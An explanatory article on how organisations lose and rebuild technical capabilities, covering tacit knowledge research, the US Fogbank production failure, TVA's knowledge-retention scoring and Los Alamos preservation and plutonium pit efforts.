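# Reconstitution drills and episodes of lost technical capability

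## What does it mean to lose a technical capability, and how can a rebuild test for it?

A technical capability is an organisation's ability to make, run or repair something, such as a material, an aircraft, a power grid or a payroll program. An organisation can lose that ability while the thing still works. The people who understood it retire, a supplier closes, the drawings go missing, or a machine takes over a task and the staff stop doing it by hand. The loss may go unnoticed until something breaks or somebody orders a new one, as happened in the United States with Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads.

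The practical question is whether an organisation could still do the work if it suddenly lost its experts, automation or AI tools, and how it could find out beforehand. Asking the staff is a weak check because people often cannot tell whether they have a skill until they try to use it. A more direct check is an unassisted rebuild test, in which people must rebuild a working system, or part of one, without the automation, experts or AI they normally rely on.

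### Restoring, rebuilding and redesigning

Reconstitution means regaining a lost capability by restoring, rebuilding or redesigning whatever provided it. Each of these methods requires quite different knowledge. For example, a small firm may find that the spreadsheet it uses to calculate wages will not open, and that the employee who wrote it has left.

A colleague restores the spreadsheet by copying a saved version back onto the computer. She has to know where the copy is and how to open it, but not how the formulas treat overtime.

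To rebuild it, she makes the spreadsheet again from the records her predecessor left, perhaps a printout of the formulas and some notes on tax codes. She must understand those records, have software that can run the formulas, and fill in whatever the notes leave out.

If there are no notes either, she has to redesign, working out a new way to calculate wages from the employment contracts and tax rules. The new method may look nothing like the old one. She needs to understand wages, and she needs an independent way to check the results because she has no earlier version to compare them with.

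Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of ability at the others. A technician who restores a server in an hour may be unable to rebuild its software, and a good engineer may redesign a part that works on its own but does not fit the surrounding machinery.

### Where a capability resides

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), an article about how states might permanently dismantle their weapons programmes, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that can unravel. For most organisations, a simpler list is enough: people, records, materials and suppliers, tools, and regular practice.

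An organisation can lose knowledge when people retire, change jobs or forget. Taber (2013), reviewing a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, reports Collins's view that a significant part of unwritten knowledge, including the craft knowledge of laboratories, lies in society and not in individuals. If Collins is right, an organisation that disperses a team may also lose knowledge that it could not recover by contacting the former members one at a time.

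Records get lost, and they go out of date as the systems they describe change. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) that systems change frequently with business needs, technology upgrades and new policies, so organisations must keep revising their recovery plans. Records can also be out of reach when people need them, so NIST says recovery staff should train until they can do their jobs without the plan, in case it is unavailable for the first few hours.

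A supplier can close, change its product or serve another customer first. NIST advises organisations to specify in the contract what priority they will have if one disaster hits many of a vendor's clients at once. Some necessities, such as electric power and telecommunications, may be outside the organisation's control. Tools wear out with use, and NIST warns that even spare equipment in storage can become obsolete or unsuitable as technologies and requirements change. Materials and tools are also likely to include hidden dependencies, which are things the system needs that no record mentions and that people notice only when they are missing.

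A technical capability depends on regular practice, which is easy to overlook because it isn't stored anywhere and has no budget line. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists practising and maintaining current skills as one purpose of a drill. Automation can end that practice without anyone deciding to. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) argues that software engineers who use AI agents to write and maintain code get fewer chances to develop a deep understanding of the systems in their care. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) adds that newcomers and experienced staff may stop working things out for themselves at the same time, leaving the newcomers with nobody to learn from.

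The evidence for this is still thin. *Epistemological Debt* is a conceptual paper. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects practitioners' accounts, including reports of fading skills, slower training of new engineers, and colleagues who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. These accounts show what engineers worry about but not how common the loss is. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment on developers' understanding of code they had produced themselves, and notes that empirical studies of missing comprehension are still rare.

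Companies that develop AI now face this question because AI writes a growing share of the code they use to build and run their models. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) warns that any software team may no longer know how its code works or why it was designed that way, even if the code works and is well structured.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Even complete and current records can fall short, because skilled people know things they have not written down and often cannot. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge for this. Collins's working definition, in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), is knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions.

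Collins had begun studying the matter three decades earlier. In 1970 he was wandering around the laboratories of the University of Essex, looking for a master's thesis topic, and chose a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser (Physics Today's *Q&A*, 2021). Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, extended the inquiry to seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. The TEA laser uses carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had prevented this by sending the discharge across the axis of the beam in pulses too short for an arc to form. It announced the device early in 1970.

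The laser made a good test case. It cost about £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or did not. Collins interviewed members of every British laboratory in the set, and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried and failed, although about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins traced twelve such links, and in four of them somebody had moved to another laboratory for a longer stay. Respondents also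 told him twice of failed attempts to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

Visits often ended in failure too, because the successful builders did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory recognised, only from earlier experience, that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property then thought insignificant. The source laboratory supplied equations for the curved profile of its electrodes, the metal parts that carry the discharge into the gas, and gave the mistaken impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory roughed out the shape with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely.

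Collins does not claim that written instructions can never suffice. He allows that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, and he mentions a British and a French laboratory that were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He also found secrecy. Early articles served mainly to claim priority, and some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Some of what the papers lacked was therefore knowledge their authors could have written down but chose not to. The set was small, and Collins himself thought a new experimental technique was unusually well suited to making his point. Still, an organisation that depends on its files has much the same problem whether the people who wrote them were secretive, short of time, or unaware of what a stranger would need.

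In the 2001 paper, Collins distinguishes these reasons. Experts may conceal tricks of the trade, or a journal may have no room for them. Expert and learner may attend to different variables, so the expert does not think to mention a detail that the learner does not think to ask about. People can convey some things only by pointing, demonstrating or letting the learner feel them. Experts also have habits whose importance they have never recognised, and abilities they exercise without knowing how, such as forming a grammatical sentence in their native language.

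His example is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. Physicists in Moscow had been reporting very high values for about twenty years before a group in Glasgow matched them in 1999, and only after the two groups had exchanged visits. The result depended heavily on the thread that held the crystal, which needed a little grease. The Russian visitor would grease a fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found by trial and error that some people's skin was too dry.

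They also learned how much patience the work took. Collins proposes that scientists publish this information with their results, and gives an example: seventeen months and about 165 runs to the first success, then around seven runs for each new sample. Anyone who sets a rebuild test needs a similar figure. If a task took its inventors seventeen months, a team's failure after a week is very little evidence that the capability has been lost.

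Tacit knowledge also affects whether rebuilding is possible. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the present designers, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense be uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to do some reinventing rather than simply copy. Similarly, a team trying to rebuild from the records may have to redesign.

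### Kinds of test

Broadly, a drill is any planned exercise of a recovery procedure, from a tabletop discussion to a real shutdown. Official definitions are narrower and differ slightly. FEMA uses "drill" for a supervised activity that usually checks one function in one organisation, while NIST distinguishes exercises, which simulate an emergency, from tests, which measure whether a system or component works in conditions close to real operation. The name matters less than how much of the real work people have to do.

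In a document review, someone reads the plans, drawings or source code and looks for gaps, without doing any of the work they describe. A review costs little and can catch a missing page or a contact list full of former employees. But reviewers can find only the omissions they can imagine, and the builders of the TEA laser could not have listed what they had left out.

In a tabletop exercise, participants meet, and a facilitator describes an emergency and asks each of them what they would do. They do not deploy any equipment. According to the UK government's good-practice guidance on exercises, a session typically lasts hours, not days, and needs relatively little preparation. The exercise can show that two departments each expect the other to make a decision. NIST considers a tabletop sufficient for systems whose loss would do little damage.

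In a component test, staff work with the actual equipment. They might restore one server from its backup, cut the power to one machine, or time how long they take to reach everyone on the emergency call list. This gives a measurement rather than an opinion, but only for that component and only while everything around it is still running.

In a full rebuild in isolation, the team has to make the whole system work on separate equipment with no connection to the live one, so a hidden dependency stops the work and the team has to find it. NIST's nearest equivalent is the full-scale exercise it prescribes for high-impact systems, in which staff switch operations to an alternative site and bring the system back to a known state, but they may do this by restoring saved copies. To test whether people can rebuild the system, the organisers have to withhold the working copy and leave only the records.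 They also have to withhold the experts, the automation or the AI if they want to test whether people can do it unassisted.

In a real shutdown, the organisation switches off the working system, or the automation that runs it, and staff have to bring it back or carry on without it. Mistakes affect real users. NIST recommends testing on the systems in daily use where feasible, but cautions that industrial control systems need such high availability that thorough testing may not be possible in a single event. A shutdown is the most realistic kind of test, but not always the most demanding. For example, turning a server off and bringing it back from last night's backup shows that staff can restore it, but doesn't test whether they could have built it.

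### Recovery time and recovery point

Recovery planners usually judge success against two targets, which NIST defines. The recovery time objective is the longest that a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources and the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, and it reflects how much data loss the work can tolerate.

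Suppose the firm with the wages spreadsheet saves a copy every Friday evening and the file fails at noon on Wednesday. The recovery point is Friday evening, and someone will have to enter the hours for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday morning again. If the firm can manage for 48 hours in all without its wages process, a limit that NIST terms the maximum tolerable downtime, and re-entering the data takes six hours, then the spreadsheet itself must be back within 42:

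recovery time objective + time to reprocess lost data ≤ maximum tolerable downtime

Shorter recovery-time targets cost more to meet. A continuously mirrored system can take over almost immediately, while recovery from tape is cheap but slow. NIST suggests that managers look for the point where the cost of recovery balances the cost of the disruption.

The firm can meet both targets by restoring saved data, even if nobody on the staff can explain a single formula. The recovery point objective concerns saved data and doesn't apply to know-how. A rebuild does need a time limit, and it makes sense to base it on how long the work took the first time and how often it failed. Collins complains that the conventions of scientific writing leave out these details.

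## How did the United States forget how to make Fogbank, and how did it recover?

In 2000 the US government decided to resume making a material code-named Fogbank, which it had stopped producing about a decade earlier. Fogbank is part of some American nuclear warheads. Its composition, purpose and manufacturing process are classified, but the case is unusually well documented because government auditors examined how officials ran the project and a weapons laboratory later published a short account of the technical fault.

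### The plant closes

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead that US Navy submarines carry on Trident missiles. The defence news site TWZ reports, in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can…*, that Y-12 shut the production building after the last W76 was completed in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the warheads, dates the decision to end production and dismantle the Fogbank facility to the early 1990s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the NNSA's statement in full.

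At the time, nobody had planned to make more Fogbank. Then the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, which suspended work on new and untested designs. In 1996 the Department of Energy began a programme to refurbish existing warheads so that they would last another 20 to 30 years. The W76 was due for refurbishment and needed new Fogbank.

By then, NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. NNSA had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. Of the old facilities, only a pilot plant for making small test quantities survived.

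### What became of the three safeguards

As early as 2000, NNSA listed Fogbank among the highest risks to the W76 programme. To reduce the risk, it planned to open a new production plant early, practise in the pilot plant while the new one was being built, and develop an alternative material that was easier to make. GAO found that NNSA carried out none of these plans properly.

NNSA had estimated that it would need two years to test and perfect the process, so it wanted the new plant running by March 2005. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. The construction schedule included no extra time for delays, although Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and late in the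 project NNSA insisted on stricter ones, which required equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because a separate organisation controlled the construction, and complaints to headquarters did not resolve it either. The plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process.

The pilot plant did useful work from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other warhead programmes with higher priority. NNSA paid for more trials in 2004, when it saw that the new plant would be late. Staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, and they adjusted the process. But they did less than NNSA had planned. GAO says they missed chances to learn more, though it does not say whether further trials would have exposed the fault that later stopped production.

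NNSA considered an alternative material in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. The Navy also strongly preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. An alternative would have meant a redesign, and with nuclear testing over, computer models were the main way to check whether it would work. The models at Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the nuclear part of the warhead, could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank.

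NNSA's confidence is hard to excuse because, in its review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, it had warned that the reasoning "we did it before so we can do it again" frequently fails. That project had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget. In the same review, NNSA advised managers to demonstrate processes early and often, which was the purpose of the pilot plant.

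### Code Blue and the first warhead

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank from the new plant. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and production plants, and began a $23 million project to develop the alternative after all. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* dates the Code Blue to September 2007, but GAO's account is more plausible because it describes the effort as an attempt to meet the September deadline. The attempt failed, and NNSA postponed the first warhead by a year.

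Fogbank production finally succeeded in the spring of 2008. GAO reported that NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 that September, and in February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted it into the stockpile. Three months later, a Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had not received any refurbished warheads (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*). An engineer at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles them, said the first was in pieces in a production cell. NNSA's spokesman replied that a federal council had accepted the final design and that the warhead was therefore technically part of the stockpile.

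Fogbank may not have caused this last delay. NNSA said the only remaining issue was possible minor defects in the system that arms and fires the warhead. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Middlebury Institute, also blamed that system. Peter Stockton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, maintained that Fogbank was still the obstacle, but he relied on unnamed sources at Pantex (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

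GAO put the cost overrun from the Fogbank problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. Of that money, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to the alternative material, and $24 million to keeping Pantex on standby during the 2008 fiscal year. Part of the standby money paid for maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Accounts that add the $23 million for the alternative material to the $69 million count it twice. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in the old warheads, and it postponed exchanging them for refurbished ones from April 2008 to April 2009.

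### The impurity that nobody had recorded

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in the second 2009 issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, gave the technical explanation. According to TWZ's account of the article, most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed it from historical records. They could copy the method but not the old plant, because a new building had to meet modern health and safety requirements.

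One step in making Fogbank was to clean an input. The modern cleaning process removed more of a particular impurity than the old one had, which made the new Fogbank purer than the original but unusable. Investigators found that the product needed some of the impurity. The old process had always left enough of it behind, so the original makers had depended on it for years without knowing. They had never documented it as a requirement, tested for it or controlled the amount.

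Once the team understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the product needed, added it deliberately as a separate step, and monitored the level. They came to understand the impurity's role better than the people who invented Fogbank had.

This is a very clear example of a hidden dependency, and better record-keeping would not have prevented it. GAO was right to criticise NNSA for keeping so few records, but even a complete and accurate set would have contained only what the original makers knew or thought worth writing down. If the instructions had said to clean the input, they would have been accurate, and a technician who cleaned it better than before would have been following them. The archive could have held a clue, such as an old analysis of the input, but nobody would have had a reason to mark it as important.

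Interviews with the retired staff would have had the same gap. Collins's laser builders also relied on features of their equipment that they had not recognised as important, but a visitor could inspect a working laser, while the Fogbank team had no working production line to visit. Former staff might still have been useful. The new team ran into failures similar to some that the original scientists had noted, and someone who had seen them before might have recognised the symptoms without being able to name the cause.

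Continuous production would probably have made the fault much easier to find. If Y-12 had still been making Fogbank when it introduced the new cleaning method, the next batches would have gone wrong and staff would have known what had just changed. After a gap of more than ten years, the building, equipment, workforce and cleaning method were all new, and any of them could have caused the fault. An organisation that stops making something loses this simple way of tracing faults, even if it keeps every document.

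Staff found the dependency by trying to make the material under new conditions and comparing the result with a known standard. Reviewing the documents could not have revealed it, and even a practical trial would have missed it if the staff had used an input cleaned in the old way. Someone designing a rebuild test could plant a similar dependency and see whether the team finds it.

NNSA says the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than, the original product" and has met its design requirements. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret. It is also not the kind of assurance the Navy wanted in 2000, because only the old batches had been through nuclear tests, and the new ones could not be tested that way after 1992.

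### Lost knowledge or bad management?

According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the United States needed newly designed nuclear warheads. They argued that refurbishment could not work in the long run because materials change and knowledgeable staff leave. The Bush administration had supported replacing ageing warheads with new designs through the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, but Congress had declined to fund it for two years, the Arms Control Association reported.

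The Los Angeles Times wrote that the W76's troubles appeared to confirm old fears that expertise would erode as Cold War scientists retired. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the paper, "It should not have happened, but it did." In the Washington Post, Walter Pincus wrote that the episode showed the weaknesses critics had complained about for years, including the lack of a trained nuclear workforce and modern facilities.

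The other side pointed to the GAO audit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) argued that the audit showed terrible mismanagement but not a lack of technical expertise. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Refurbishment Problems Reported* also presented the audit as a list of management failures. Lewis thought that NNSA had managed Fogbank badly but that this did not justify alarm about the country's ability to maintain its deterrent.

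In its August 2009 answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank or the knowledge of how to make it. It said that it had needed to recreate a production capacity from nothing, and that such difficulties are normal with any complex material. But it conceded that the retirement of many experienced staff had complicated the work.

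This denial is defensible only if "knowledge of how to manufacture" means having records of the process. The team had historical records from which to reconstruct the process, but following it did not produce usable Fogbank. If the phrase means being able to make the material, NNSA did not have that knowledge in 2007. Los Alamos, one of NNSA's own laboratories, used the words "lost knowledge" in the title of its article. That phrase is slightly inaccurate too, because nobody had ever known about the impurity; NNSA had lost the combination of plant, people and habits that happened to supply it.

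The first argument from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that expertise was not lacking, is also too strong. GAO wrote that NNSA recognised at the outset that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make Fogbank. By August the Center was more careful, saying in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) that poor planning and incompetent management had at least as much to do with the problems as the shortage of trained staff or modern facilities.

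The dates support this more careful version. The new plant opened around the spring of 2006 and was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so relearning the process took about two years, as NNSA had originally estimated. If the plant had opened on time in March 2005 and work had gone at the same pace, NNSA would have had the material in the spring of 2007, several months before the first warhead was due. GAO also observed that the programme was delayed by almost exactly as long as the plant's opening. The calculation is rough, because the Code Blue brought in help that an ordinary schedule might not have included, and GAO itself claims only that better management might have avoided the delay. Still, it suggests that although NNSA needed the two years to recover the lost knowledge, the warhead was late because of bad management.

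Neither explanation is a good argument for new warheads. A replacement warhead would also have needed production plants and people to run them, and GAO thought that the same management failures cast doubt on NNSA's ability to build one. But Nuclear Watch New Mexico goes too far when it concludes from the Los Alamos article that existing programmes are more than sufficient to keep the stockpile reliable, because the recovery of one material is weak evidence for that.

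NNSA never recovered the ability to make a plastic needed for the B61 bomb, the other weapon in GAO's audit. It planned to reuse the existing plastic but found that this did not work properly under certain conditions. It then tried to develop a substitute, which added $11 million to the cost, but could not make one that held its shape and performed as required. NNSA finished on time only because the military relaxed a requirement, retired bombs supplied enough of the old plastic, and the number of bombs to refurbish fell by about two-thirds. The requirement dated from the 1960s and described conditions that the military no longer used, but it took until March 2006 to change it. Much of the effort to replace the plastic had therefore been unnecessary.

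The Department of Energy announced the end of the W76 refurbishment in *DOE AND NNSA Celebrate W76-1 Life Extension Program* (2019) and called the programme "under budget and ahead of schedule". Whether it was ahead of schedule depends on which schedule is used. According to GAO's later notes on its recommendations, NNSA revised the programme's targets several times, moving the planned completion date from 2017 to 2019 and reducing the number of warheads.

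GAO made nine recommendations in 2009 and eventually closed two of them as not implemented. One was to set realistic schedules that leave time for unexpected technical problems. The other was to make the managers who build new plants coordinate with the managers who need them, to avoid another delay like the one at the Fogbank plant. GAO was still finding problems with the facilities for nearly every kind of warhead material, from plutonium cores to lithium. In March 2020 a GAO director reminded Congress of Fogbank when she testified that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

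## Can know-how be preserved before the experts leave?

Most of the people who knew how to make Fogbank retired or left while nobody was making it. Retirement is one of the easier losses to foresee, and an employer often has several years to find out what an expert knows and teach it to someone else. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public power company, developed one of the best-known methods for this.

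### How the TVA decides whose knowledge to save

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) started its knowledge-retention work in 1999, after it worked out that about 4,000 people, or 30% of its workforce, could retire within five years, according to Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009). Many jobs in its power plants took two to four years to learn. Some older employees had built the plants they were running, and earlier job cuts had removed the junior colleagues who would normally have learned from them. TVA's own guide to the method, *Knowledge Retention*, describes all this.

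The first step is to score each post from 1 to 5 on two scales, which the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) sets out. The retirement factor depends on when the holder expects to retire, and a 5 means this fiscal year or next. For the position risk factor, a manager estimates how hard it would be to replace the person. Here a 5 means critical and unique knowledge, without which reliability or safety could suffer significantly. TVA multiplies the two:

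retirement factor × position risk factor = total attrition factor

Suppose an instrument technician plans to retire next year, which scores 5, and her manager rates her post 4. Multiplying the two scores gives 20, the level at which TVA requires immediate action and a replacement plan with due dates. A colleague in an identical post expects to retire in the third fiscal year, which scores 4 on the scale in training slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste that teaches the same method. His total is 16, so his post does not need a replacement plan yet.

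A score reaches 20 only with two fives or a five and a four. A post with unique, safety-critical knowledge scores at most 15 if its holder has a retirement factor of 3, so the retirement date is very important. TVA asks employees when they intend to retire. About 80% answer, and TVA assumes the rest will retire at 56. But the TVA Office of the Inspector General found that 64% of the employees who retired in fiscal year 2005 left earlier than TVA had expected. Human resources staff said that some employees were uneasy about how managers would use the dates, and that others did not understand their retirement benefits.

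The score also covers only retirement. A 40-year-old who is the only person able to repair a critical machine would score 1 × 5 = 5, even though she could resign at any time.

For the posts that score highly, TVA interviews the holders and their supervisors. It asks general questions, such as what TVA will miss most when the person leaves, and specific ones about tasks, facts, contacts, and what is likely to go wrong and how to fix it. Managers then consider how important each item of knowledge is, how soon TVA could lose it, how hard it is to pass on, and what it would cost to recover. They can have someone write the knowledge down, train a successor, find another person who already has it, or replace the equipment so that the knowledge is no longer needed.

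In one of three examples TVA gives, managers worried about losing a systems engineer it calls Ron, but found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well. In another, an office worker, Donna, was the expert on several reports that TVA prepared only once a year. She already had detailed files and checklists and only had to explain them to her successor.

Byron, a steamfitter foreman, had a skill that was harder to preserve. He could judge whether a pipe was corroding inside by tapping it with a particular wrench and listening. TVA filmed him doing it and asked him to coach several colleagues. The film shows where and how he taps, but the skill lies in recognising the sound, so the coaching probably mattered more.

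### Awards and an audit

TVA's programme won an award for innovative practice in 2003, and *Fortune* reported in 2006 that John Deere, Chevron and the World Bank had adopted many of its methods. The same year, the TVA Office of the Inspector General checked how thoroughly TVA was following them. The workforce database listed 41 high-priority posts in an organisation of about 12,600 people. The nuclear division had 23 of these posts and had reported on its plans, some of which were much further along than others. The other 18 were in three divisions that had sent human resources no information about their plans.

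Because the information was missing, nobody at headquarters could tell whether those divisions had done anything about nearly half of the posts that TVA itself considered urgent. TVA's human resources staff also told the inspectors that less knowledge was at risk than they had thought. Ron's case makes this believable, but the low number of urgent posts is weak evidence for it, because so few combinations reach 20.

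The method spread to the nuclear industry through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its 2006 guidance on the risk of knowledge loss follows the same three steps: assess the risk, decide how to capture the critical knowledge, then monitor and evaluate the results. Ed Boyles, who had worked at TVA for 26 years, was the first author of a later article on the subject, *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009). The IAEA also offers visits by specialists who review how an organisation manages its knowledge.

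### Interviews and archives

An interview can capture an expert's contacts, warnings, reasons for past decisions, and the location of useful files. It can capture only what the expert can put into words and the interviewer thinks to ask about. For example, no interviewer would have asked the makers of Fogbank about a particular impurity, because nobody knew it was important.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has recorded more than 100 videos of its experts over eight years, many shortly before they retired, according to *The knowledge issue* (2026), the lab's magazine issue on preserving and sharing expertise. Participation is voluntary. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says that staff were too busy to record much when the United States was still testing, and that a lot of what they knew is now gone. Videos help preserve such knowledge, but someone watching ten years later cannot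 ask the speaker questions.

The laboratory also has an archive, the National Security Research Center, which now holds tens of millions of items. The center opened in June 2019 and gave researchers a reading room and a way to search the catalogue of the laboratory's classified vault. Until then, the notebooks of retired scientists had mostly been forgotten unless the scientist was famous, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Read all about it* (2019).

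Finding the right document is also difficult. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's documents by hand, so they built a search tool called Terrier. It uses language models to summarise documents and pick out keywords. Users type a question and get results from the documents. Early versions were unreliable because the software that turned scanned pages into text often misread them, which made the indexing poor. Terrier now covers more than two million documents, so it probably still leaves out most of the collection.

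The archive includes production records from the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made most of the country's plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for the archive, writes in the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine that the plant's staff documented every process in detail and that these records now help Los Alamos make better decisions about pits.

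The records are worth having because a new team can see what its predecessors tried, what specifications they worked to, and which problems they noticed. But Kritter gives no example of the records improving a decision, and no archivist can know whether a description of a process is complete.

An organisation can make its archive more useful by recording reasons as well as results. Engineers on the W93, a new warhead for Navy submarines, are writing down why they make each decision, because they expect this to save time on the next design.

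### Learning beside an expert

Los Alamos is the only place in the United States that makes pits, so it cannot hire people who already know how to make them. Since 2020 it has run an academy for new workers who will handle nuclear materials in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves that protect workers from radiation and contamination. The academy has trained nearly 1,000 people. Trainees attend lectures, pass written tests, and practise in a mock facility that contains no radioactive material, with one trainer for every three students. After a one-to-one practical assessment, they learn their specific job from a mentor. They must requalify every two years.

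A writer for the Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine tried part of the course under Daniel Garcia, who had spent 19 years working in gloveboxes. At first she was inclined to pinch objects between finger and thumb. Garcia told her that this could strain her muscles. He put his hands into the box beside hers and picked up a roll of tape to show her how to grip with all her fingers. After a few tries she could lift the tape too. A manual could contain the same advice, but Garcia could also demonstrate the grip and watch her try it.

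Unlike records and interviews, apprenticeship does not require the expert to know in advance what to explain, because the learner's mistakes reveal it. The learner also sees how the expert deals with unplanned faults. At a Los Alamos X-ray facility, new physics graduates spend about six months working beside the particle accelerator operators before starting their own research. The operators teach them to troubleshoot magnets, power supplies and vacuum systems. One of the graduates says college courses do not cover this.

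But apprenticeship is slow and reaches few people at once. The accelerator programme took on three graduates in its first year and four in its second. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist at the laboratory, says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in the physics of weapons design. More than half of the laboratory's staff have worked there for less than five years. If the design groups are similar, they have many learners for each person able to teach.

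Experts can also pass on mistaken beliefs, as the first builders of the TEA laser did about its electrodes. Apprentices need real work to practise on, so apprenticeship fails when an organisation stops production entirely.

Employers can be tempted to hire experienced people instead of training their own because it is cheaper. In the first half of fiscal year 2006, TVA hired 279 experienced people from other organisations and only 114 trainees and others it intended to develop itself. Experienced recruits may know how to run a power plant, but they cannot know the peculiarities of TVA's plants. The TVA Office of the Inspector General recommended that TVA put more emphasis on developing its own people.

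### What was missing when production restarted

Restarts show more clearly how much preservation achieves, because people have to use whatever their predecessors left. Three cases, involving plutonium pits, British submarines and a Moon rocket engine, had different outcomes.

Rocky Flats could make more than 1,000 pits a year until 1989, when it closed after an FBI raid investigating safety and environmental violations. In 1996 the Department of Energy decided to resume production on a small scale at Los Alamos. GAO reports that the laboratory made its first pits for use in weapons in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed. The laboratory could make up to 10 a year, and it stopped in 2012 when it had made as many as the government needed at the time.

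In 2014 a joint council of the Departments of Defense and Energy told Congress that the United States needed to make 50 to 80 plutonium pits a year. Congress required NNSA to be able to make 80 a year in 2027, and later moved the date to 2030. NNSA plans to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina. In 2021 its acting head told Congress that it would reach 80 a year two to five years late, and an independent review that year suggested it would do so in 2036.

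Los Alamos mostly lacked adequate facilities, and even perfect records from Rocky Flats would not have given it a larger building or a trained workforce. According to GAO, its plutonium building had outdated safety systems, too little capacity for chemical analysis and waste, and above all too little floor space, because it also housed other plutonium work. Safety concerns contributed to a two-and-a-half-year shutdown of production processes between 2013 and 2016. NNSA spent more than $5 billion over two decades on modernising and sustaining its plutonium work.

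In 2023 GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for the capability to make 80 pits a year. NNSA agreed to estimate the full lifetime cost, but by April 2026 it had not produced an estimate that met GAO's standards, according to a GAO update. Cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects, which include uranium facilities as well as pit plants, rose from about $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, according to ENR's report on GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026).

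The law also set interim minimums of 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked NNSA whether it had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say because the information was classified. In April 2026 the Secretary of Energy told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*).

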